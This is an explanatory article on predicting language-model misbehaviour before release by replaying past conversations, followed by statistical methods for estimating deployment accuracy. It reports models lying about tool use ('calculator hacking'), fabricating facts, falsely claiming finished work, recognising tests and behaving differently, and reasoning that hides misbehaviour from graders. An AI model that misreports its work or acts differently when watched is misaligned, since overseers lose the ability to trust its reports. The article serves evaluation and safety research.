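A developer with a model already in service can test a new one on real conversations instead of invented questions. Suppose the billing firm uses assistant B and wants to replace it with A. The firm could take last month's chats, cut each one off after a customer's message, and have A write the next reply. The test would then contain the same share of disputes as last month's chats, and the same vague or angry messages. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations and calls it deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

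### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes one reply to each shortened conversation, with instructions and tools as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer wasn't already tracking.
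4. The developer adds any new kind to its list and fixes the grading instructions for every kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

Fixing the graders in advance stops anyone from adjusting them later to make a forecast look right.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment, and most of the others involve dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. In "calculator hacking", the model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as though it had run a search.

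The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts and three hypotheses on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The model was already out by then, so the final forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release it.

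### How accurate the forecasts were

These are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

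OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the launches. With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would mean a real rate of 6.7 or 15. Some errors were about ten times larger. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that could come from knowing which behaviours are common or rare, which the old rates already show.

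The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat the simple assumption that every rate stays the same as with GPT-5.2. The results didn't support this. To score a forecast p, they used

Loss = −( K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p) ) / N

where N is the number of real replies and K is the number the grader flagged. The loss is low if the observed count would be unsurprising under the forecast. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). A few common behaviours dominate this average. The simulation's large loss on fabricated facts and its large gain on lying about tools almost cancel, and most of the remaining difference comes from calculator hacking.

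Williams and colleagues also predicted that the simulation would forecast more accurately than a test OpenAI already used, which consists of difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Failure rates on such prompts are far higher than in ordinary use, so the researchers converted those rates into forecasts by fitting a line, on a logarithmic scale, to the results for three earlier models. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, the researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they found and corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The difficult-prompt forecasts are also a weak baseline, since each line was fitted to only three points.

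The simulation did better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Over three launches, the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in seven. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. These figures cover only large changes, and nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 cases, including the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

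The remaining hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of this size, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion still depends on the audit detecting any new behaviour that appears at least ten times. The main evidence that it can is that it would have found calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1, in a simulation of that model's launch. But the researchers ran that check in hindsight, and calculator hacking was fairly common.

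### Where the errors came from

Calculator hacking was 21 times as common with GPT-5.4 as the simulation had forecast. This gap is too large to be due to chance. At the real rate, the roughly 200,000 replayed conversations would have contained about 70 cases, but the forecast implies only three or four.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own deployment. Let F be the forecast, which comes from GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations. Let S be the rate when GPT-5.4 replies again to its own conversations, and R the real rate. Then

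R/F = (R/S) × (S/F)

R and S involve the same model and the same source of conversations, so apart from chance, any difference between them comes from the simulated environment, such as a search tool that works differently. S and F involve the same model and environment, so the difference comes from the change in conversations. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below it, the errors partly cancel.

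The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask a new model. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on. They have since corrected this.

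OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives a median environment error of only 1.2 for disallowed content in a simulation of GPT-5.5. The figure excludes any error from changes in the conversations. The simulation had also changed so much that OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated replies from it and GPT-5.5 to conversations from the same source, then compared the results. Errors that affect both models equally cancel out in this comparison. OpenAI predicted a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

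The age of the sampled conversations also affects the forecast. In the main study, the rate for a typical category varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may partly explain this. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

Simulation is harder for coding agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the developer is trying to predict, so a second language model simulates the tools' responses. To test this on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, the researchers showed a judge model one real ending and one simulated ending and asked which was real. At first, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to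 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the model simulating the tools had access to the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models reply to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with rates in real use.

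The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old. In 95% of cases, they were off by less than a factor of 11. An auditor could therefore usually distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 100 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but often couldn't say whether a model meets a particular limit.

WildChat was also moderately useful for comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each kind of misbehaviour, once by their WildChat rates and once by their real rates. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. In a related test by Williams and colleagues, WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

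The forecasts were much worse for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. Raw errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this gap, since the average error for misalignment as a whole, including these six categories, was a factor of 3.6. WildChat has few examples of such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

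Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the grader, the average misalignment error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them nearly identically. That could mean ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or that both methods mostly measure general quality. The researchers couldn't check the ranking against the other companies' private traffic.

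### Models that recognise a test

Language models can recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may act differently as a result. Similarly, a learner driver may check every mirror during a driving test but not when driving alone.

Williams and colleagues looked for three signs that GPT-5.2 suspected it was being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored.

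| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The standard tests were easy to recognise from clues such as exam-style questions. Some real conversations also looked like tests, often because users were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork. A commenter on the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors make models suspicious, and that this explains why the simulation's rates were slightly lower than those in real traffic.

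A later simulation of coding work matched real traffic less closely. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each replied to 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so the comparison isn't exact. The rate of metagaming was almost the same in both simulated and real traffic, but the judge picked the simulated ending as real only 42.6% of the time, so it could sometimes tell the difference.

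Replaying conversations could itself hint to a model that it is being tested, because the earlier replies come from the old model. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models can tell, more often than chance, when someone has inserted or edited replies attributed to them. For dangerous tasks, some suspicion may be unavoidable. The UK AI Security Institute points out in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a model could reasonably guess that such a task is a test.

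### Does recognition change behaviour?

Evidence is mixed on how telling a model it is being evaluated changes its behaviour. In one experiment from *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, telling models that safety researchers would review their responses made Claude Opus 4.7 about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests and a Qwen model 22 points more likely. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning. Refusals may drop because a model treats the requests as hypothetical, as one did in its reasoning when it carried out harmful requests in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025).

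Other researchers edited the models' reasoning directly. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues tried this with open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

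These findings can be consistent if recognising a test affects a model's behaviour without appearing in its written reasoning. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open-weight models differed between test prompts and real ones. Yet on a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it recognised the test, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses contained one. Such signs were so rare that a strong correlation would have been hard to find. Still, a developer can't assume from the absence of these signs that a model hasn't recognised a test.

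Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found stated awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of its test samples from Astra, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. A developer can't simply adjust such rates upwards, because some models behave worse when they think they are being tested.

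### What replayed conversations leave out

The main study left out ChatGPT users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues checked the forecasts against real traffic with the same exclusions, so the results don't show how well the method works on the traffic it left out. The published checks also come from one developer, which had an interest in the result, and outsiders can't repeat them without its private data.

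The same graders produced both the forecasts and the measured deployment rates. If a grader misses half of the lies about tools in both, a forecast of 200 and a measured rate of 200 will match even though the true rate is 400.

A grader that reads a model's reasoning may also miss more misbehaviour as models change. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness, the reduction was a similar 57%. But OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Some of the reduction could therefore come from misbehaviour that the grader missed, and the interval doesn't allow for that.

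Each simulation covers a single reply, whereas a real user would respond to the new model and perhaps change the direction of the conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but the models were fairly similar. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Old conversations are least informative about new uses. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents based on Astra that run all the time, and ordinary chats with earlier models can't show what people will ask of them. The billing firm would have a smaller version of this problem if assistant A could issue refunds and B could not. Last month's chats show only what customers asked of an assistant that could explain their bills but not issue refunds. Once it can issue them, customers may ask for different things or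 invent reasons for a refund.

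## How can an interval be built for the setting of use?

Replaying old conversations requires access to the new model and a large set of logs, and many buyers have neither. The billing firm can still estimate its deployment accuracy, with an interval that allows for more than sampling error. The method depends on whether the firm has counts of the questions customers ask, a few hundred answers checked by people, scores from several sites, or only a judgement about how far off the test could be.

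### Reweighting the test

The billing test has three routine questions for every dispute. Suppose the firm sorts its recent chats and finds that half are disputes. Reweighting keeps the test results and changes how much each type of question counts:

Estimate = Σ wₖ aₖ

SE² = Σ wₖ² aₖ(1 − aₖ) / nₖ

Here wₖ is the share of type k in use, aₖ is the test accuracy on that type, and nₖ is the number of test questions of that type. The estimate is 0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 61%, or 77%. The standard error is 2.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 72% to 82% and excludes the original score of 85%.

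The margin has grown from 3.5 points to 5.0 because disputes now count for half the result but make up only a quarter of the test. Writing 200 more disputes would reduce the margin to 3.1 points, while writing 200 more routine questions instead would reduce it only to 4.9.

The shares are estimates too. If the firm sorted 200 chats, its figure of 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points, which widens the margin on the accuracy from 5.0 to 5.5 points. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) allows for this by letting the shares be fixed numbers or probability distributions.

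The choice of weights can change a published result by several percentage points. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a language model answered 232 kinds of question about patients' records. Its accuracy was 89.6% with every answer weighted equally and 84.0% with every kind of question weighted equally. It averaged 96.1% on questions about whether a patient had received a drug or had a particular event, but 62.0% on questions about when events happened. A hospital that mainly needs dates should expect much lower accuracy than either overall figure. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends weighting each subject in a benchmark by how often users encounter it. This is possible only if the developer publishes the score for each subject.

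Reweighting assumes that accuracy within each type is the same in the test and in use. If the assistant gets 61% of the staff's disputes right but 50% of customers' disputes, deployment accuracy is 71.5%, just below the interval. This gap can't be detected from the test results or the chat counts. Reweighting also requires the test to include every type of question customers ask, because a type with no results has no accuracy to weight.

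An evaluator can try to account for differences among questions of the same type by giving each question its own weight, equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in the test. Nobody knows these probabilities for pieces of text, so researchers estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish test questions from those asked in real use. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives a test question probability c of coming from real use, the question's weight is c/(1 − c). A test question with a 75% chance of coming from real use therefore gets a weight of 3.

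With the correct weights, this works as long as the chance of success on a given text is the same on the benchmark as in use. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested weighting on a related problem. They had language models judge answers and state their confidence, then tried to carry corrections to that confidence from one kind of task to another, such as from mathematics to summarising. Weighting worked when the researchers had created the difference between the datasets themselves, but it brought no benefit between real tasks, whose texts barely overlapped. A correction based on 16 labelled examples from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for an unweighted correction carried over from the old task.

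Weighting can also fail on texts that look very similar. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) used GPT-4.1's results on MATH, a set of competition problems, to estimate its performance on altered versions of such problems. They combined the weights with a second model that predicts errors, so that the estimate would be correct if either the weights or the predictions were correct. The estimates were still too optimistic, especially for problems whose underlying logic had changed.

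Weights can correct only for differences detected by the model used to calculate them. Several of the simpler language models that the researchers used for this detected almost no difference between the original problems and the hardest altered ones. An evaluator would have been wrong to conclude from this that the two sets were well matched.

### Combining a grader with human checks

To find out whether customers' disputes are harder than the staff's, someone has to look at answers from real use. Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample checked by people to correct the average of a machine grader's scores on a much larger set of answers.

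Suppose the firm runs a pilot and logs 10,000 answers, of which the grader passes 82%. Supervisors then check a random 200. They find that the grader wrongly passed 14 and wrongly failed 4, so it overstated the number of good answers by 10 in 200, or 5 points. The corrected estimate is 77%. In symbols, with h equal to 1 if a person passes an answer and g equal to 1 if the grader does:

Estimate = average of g over all N answers + average of (h − g) over the n checked answers

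SE² = Var(g)/N + Var(h − g)/n

The difference h − g is −1 on 14 answers, +1 on 4 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 18/200 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The standard error is √(0.148/10,000 + 0.0875/200), which is 2.1 points, and the margin is 4.2 points. With the supervisors' 200 verdicts alone, the margin would be 5.8 points, and the firm would need about 390 verdicts to match the combined method.

Without the correction, the firm would report 82% plus or minus 0.8 points, an interval centred 5 points too high. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found the same problem when they tested five versions of a chatbot on 4,961 prompts. Their 95% intervals from a judge's raw scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. GPT-5 supplied the "true" values, so the experiment supports the statistical method but doesn't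 show how well GPT-5 agrees with people. When only 5% of the answers had expensive GPT-5 labels, about 90% of the uncertainty came from the correction, so labelling more of the answers would have helped far more than collecting new ones.

Evaluators often skip the correction because their grader agrees well with people. The billing grader agrees with the supervisors on 91% of answers, but its overall result is still 5 points too high. Arawjo found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is plausible because a consistent grader has little random error, so even a small bias can look statistically significant.

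A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's contribution by a number λ, chosen to minimize the standard error. For the billing grader, the best λ is about 0.8, which reduces the margin from 4.2 to 4.0 points. For a grader that guesses at random, λ is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

With plenty of logged answers, the best possible margin is √(1 − r²) times the margin from the labels alone, where r is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a grader is worth using if r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if r² is below 0.2. At 0.2, a grader would narrow the margin by only 11%. The billing grader's r² is 0.54. Arawjo's software doesn't calculate anything from fewer than 15 human labels.

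An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator from medical screening, uses the grader's error rates:

Accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of answers the grader passes, q₁ is the share of good answers it passes, and q₀ is the share of bad answers it fails. In the firm's sample, the grader passed 150 of 154 good answers and failed 32 of 46 bad ones, so the estimate is again 77%.

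The two corrections give different results when the assistant's accuracy changes after the human check. If the grader passes only 70% of next month's answers and its error rates stay the same, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 59%. Subtracting the old 5 points would give 65%, which is too high because the grader now has more wrong answers to pass by mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) examines which corrections remain valid after such a change. The Rogan–Gladen estimator does if the grader's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. This condition fails if, for example, one assistant's wrong answers are more fluent than another's.

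*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can be badly misleading. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. An LLM judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

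The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The formula's denominator, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 greatly magnifies errors. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead by 15 points, but its interval of 6 to 24 still did not contain the true lead. On mathematics questions, where the judge was better, the PPI++ intervals contained the true difference.

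People must also check a random sample of answers, not just the ones that users rate or complain about. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose quality appeared to be 34% based on user feedback but was estimated at 83% after correction.

Finally, the correction applies to only one assistant, grader and group of customers. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking some new answers whenever any of these changes, to see whether the corrected scores are still right on average. Their check showed that the corrected scores for a deliberately unhelpful chatbot were far too high. But with only 50 new labels, the firm's estimate of the grader's average error would have a margin of about 8 points, so the firm could easily miss a 5-point change.

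### A site nobody has tested

Suppose the vendor has installed the assistant at five companies and measured its accuracy on a large random sample of questions at each. The scores are 88%, 84%, 79%, 71% and 83%, and a sixth company wants to know what to expect. Statisticians who combine medical trials from different hospitals use a random-effects model for this kind of problem:

Score at site i = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

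Here μ is the average accuracy over all sites of this kind, uᵢ is site i's true difference from that average, eᵢ is sampling error, and τ is the standard deviation of u. With large samples, e is negligible and τ is roughly the standard deviation of the five scores, 6.4 points. The mean score is 81%, with a standard error of 6.4/√5, or 2.9 points. With only five sites, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval for μ runs from 73% to 89%.

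The sixth company needs a prediction interval, which is meant to contain the true accuracy at one new site:

Prediction interval = mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

With t at 2.78, the margin is 19.6 points, so the prediction interval runs from 61% to 100%, where it is capped. If the vendor had hundreds of sites, the interval for μ would be very narrow, but the prediction interval would still run from about 68% to 94% because the sites themselves differ.

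Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed this interval because researchers were reporting only the mean. They compared eight real trials whose results showed no sign of differing with 80 invented trials whose results varied widely. The two sets had the same mean and confidence interval, but only the first set would let a doctor rely on the treatment having a similar effect.

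If the samples at each site are small, some of the spread is sampling error. With 50 questions per site, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. Subtracting its square from 6.4² and taking the square root gives a τ of about 3.3 points, which narrows the prediction interval to between 69% and 93%.

Five sites are too few to estimate τ well, so Higgins and colleagues use a larger multiplier (3.18 for five sites), which lowers the bottom of the vendor's interval to 59%. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, found no convincing theoretical basis for that choice and tested it against other methods in simulations. With seven studies that differed substantially, most methods covered a new study's true value only 80% to 90% of the time on average. A bootstrap method averaged close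 to 95%, but its individual intervals varied widely. With five studies, about 60% of them covered more than 99% of the possible true values and a few covered only 20% to 60%, and a company with a single interval can't tell which kind it has.

The formula also assumes that true accuracies follow a bell curve. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* discusses this condition. Finally, the formula assumes that the new site is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that before seeing any scores, nobody has a reason to expect it to do better or worse than the others. If the site that scored 71% has unusually complicated tariffs and the sixth company does too, 71% is a better guide than the mean.

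Prediction intervals for language models can be very wide. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* combines 39 studies. The average accuracy was 63.7%, with a confidence interval of 60% to 67% and a prediction interval of 30% to 92%. Part of the spread comes from combining different models, but results for ChatGPT-4 alone also varied widely.

A prediction interval for one system may not suit another. *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* tested language models at identifying a heart procedure from reports at three clinical sites. Llama 3 70B scored between 95.5% and 100%. Meditron-7B scored 60%, 21% and 39%, and BioMistral-7B scored 38%, 78% and 61%. Meditron did worst at the site where BioMistral did best, so no site was simply harder than the others.

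### Generalizability theory

Sites are one of several sources of variation, and educational testers have long used generalizability theory to separate such sources. Classical test theory has a single error term, while generalizability theory divides the error into parts due to raters, test items, occasions and so on (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025). An evaluator first runs a G-study, which estimates the size of each part, and then uses those estimates in a D-study to work out how precise other test designs would be.

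For example, if the vendor can afford to check 2,000 answers, with a τ of 6.4 points and accuracy near 81%, the standard error for μ depends on how it spreads them:

| Design | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 site, 2,000 answers | 6.5 |
| 5 sites, 400 answers each | 3.0 |
| 20 sites, 100 answers each | 1.7 |

A vendor who treated the 2,000 answers from one site as a random sample of everyone's questions would report a standard error of 0.9 points, about a seventh of the real one.

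This calculation treats sites as random draws from a larger group, but some features of a test are fixed choices. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the wording of instructions as random, and the model, temperature and scoring method as fixed. For a fixed choice, the evaluator has to try several options and report how much the result changes.

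Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, applied generalizability theory to four safety benchmarks, using six models on their own and in three kinds of surrounding software. The reliability of a combined safety score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be useless or very good at distinguishing the models. The kind of software that splits a task into pieces lowered safety scores by 7.3 points on average, but on a test of flattery it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that evaluators have to test each combination of model and software.

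### How wrong could the estimate be?

Each of these methods relies on something the evaluator can't fully check. For example, Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee a good correction of a judge's confidence in a new setting when the only labelled answers come from an old one, because two settings can look identical without labels and still need different corrections.

Sensitivity analysis accepts this and works out how large an error would matter. Let Δ be the largest plausible difference between deployment accuracy and the quantity that the method estimates. The wider interval is

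Estimate ± (margin + Δ)

If the true difference is no larger than Δ, this interval contains deployment accuracy at least 95% of the time. Suppose an experienced clerk thinks the assistant's accuracy on customers' disputes could be up to 8 points above or below its accuracy on the staff's. Disputes are half of the questions, so Δ is 4 points, and the reweighted interval widens from 72%–82% to 68%–86%.

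The firm can also work backwards from its decision. Suppose it will use the assistant only if the lower end of the interval is at least 70%. The lower end of the reweighted interval is 72%, so the decision would change if accuracy on disputes were 57% instead of 61%. The clerk thinks an even larger drop is plausible, so the firm needs better evidence before it goes ahead. If the decision would change only at 30%, the clerk's doubts wouldn't affect it.

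The clerk's 8 points are a judgement. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael offer a formula that ties such a judgement to data:

Largest error = ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The firm can calculate σ, the typical error in predicting from the recorded features whether an answer is correct. It can also calculate ν, which is 1 if the test and use have the same mix of recorded features and rises as the weights become more uneven. If the firm records only the type of question, σ is 0.329 and ν is 1.155.

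The other three numbers describe features the firm hasn't recorded, such as whether the customer is angry. C_Y is large if including them would greatly improve the predictions, C_D is large if including them would greatly change the weights, and ρ is 1 if the two effects are perfectly correlated.

Nobody can measure these numbers without the missing feature, but the firm can roughly gauge their size by leaving out a feature it does know, the type of question. The product of the three would then be 0.224, and the formula would give an error of 8 points, exactly the difference between 85% and 77%. An unrecorded feature as important as the type of question could therefore shift the new estimate by up to 0.224 × 0.329 × 1.155, or 8.5 points.

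In the experiment with altered mathematics problems, this bound reached GPT-4.1's true performance once the researchers assumed strong enough hidden features. They had to assume much stronger ones for problems whose logic had changed. But they found the necessary strength by looking at the correct answers for the altered problems, so the experiment doesn't show that someone without those answers would have chosen a suitable strength.

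Some worst-case bounds need no such judgement. Suppose 10% of customers don't let the firm keep their chats, and the assistant is 77% accurate for the rest. Overall accuracy would be 69.3% if it got everything wrong for the missing 10%, and 79.3% if it got everything right. Sampling error widens this range. With 40% of chats missing, the range would be 46% to 86%, which is too wide for most decisions.

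Methods that assume very little often have this problem. Afrin and Shihab built a test that rejects a confidence correction only when the data show that its error must be too large. The test met its stated error rate, but even with 1,024 labels it had only a 13% chance of detecting a faulty correction.

### Which method, and when to run a trial

| Method | Data needed | Main way it fails | Interval in the example |
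|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Test results by type and the share of each type in use | Customers' questions are harder than test questions of the same type | 72% to 82% |
| Prediction-powered inference | Many logged answers and a random sample that people have checked | The checked sample isn't random, or something changes after the check | 73% to 81% |
| Prediction interval | Scores from several sites | There are few sites, or the new one is unlike them | 61% to 100% |
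| Sensitivity analysis | An estimate and a limit on its error | The limit is too low | 68% to 86% |

The firm can reweight its test before the assistant has answered any customers, because it can count disputes in its clerks' old chats. Once a pilot is running, human checks are better evidence because they also detect differences between the test and real use within each type of question. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that stand in for survey respondents. Reweighting corrects for a different mix of people but stays biased if similar people respond differently in the two groups. Labelled data can correct that bias. Evaluators can also combine the methods. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses inexpensive automatic scores to make a reweighted estimate more precise.

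A firm that can afford to check 400 random answers from its pilot may not need any of these methods. At 77% accuracy, the margin is 4.1 points, slightly narrower than with 200 checks and the basic grader correction, and the firm doesn't have to build or maintain a grader. A grader is worth building when each check is expensive, as in law or medicine, or when the firm wants a new estimate every week.

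None of the four methods can show whether customers are better off with the assistant. For that, the firm needs a trial that randomly sends customers to either the assistant or a clerk and compares an outcome such as whether they have to write in again. If 70% of customers now get their problem solved the first time, the firm would need about 1,250 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. A trial is the better choice when the result depends on how people use the answers, as it did for the chatbot users who described their symptoms incompletely. When errors could do serious harm, the firm can have clerks approve each reply during the trial, but the trial would then measure the assistant and the clerks together.

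## How should such a claim be worded?

Once the billing firm has an interval for its own customers, the manager has to report it in words. The people who act on the report, such as the finance director, will probably never see the calculation. They need to know what the number refers to and how far to trust it. Published AI evaluations often leave out one or both of these.

### Current practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept.

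Few benchmarks came close to the idealised sampling model. Only 17.1% had even some items drawn at random from a defined range of tasks, and another 12.3% used only data that was easy to get, such as old exams. Using such data can limit a claim in ways that nobody notices. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on them wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

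Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Adding an interval to the rest would help, but the usual interval assumes random sampling, which most of them didn't use. About half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

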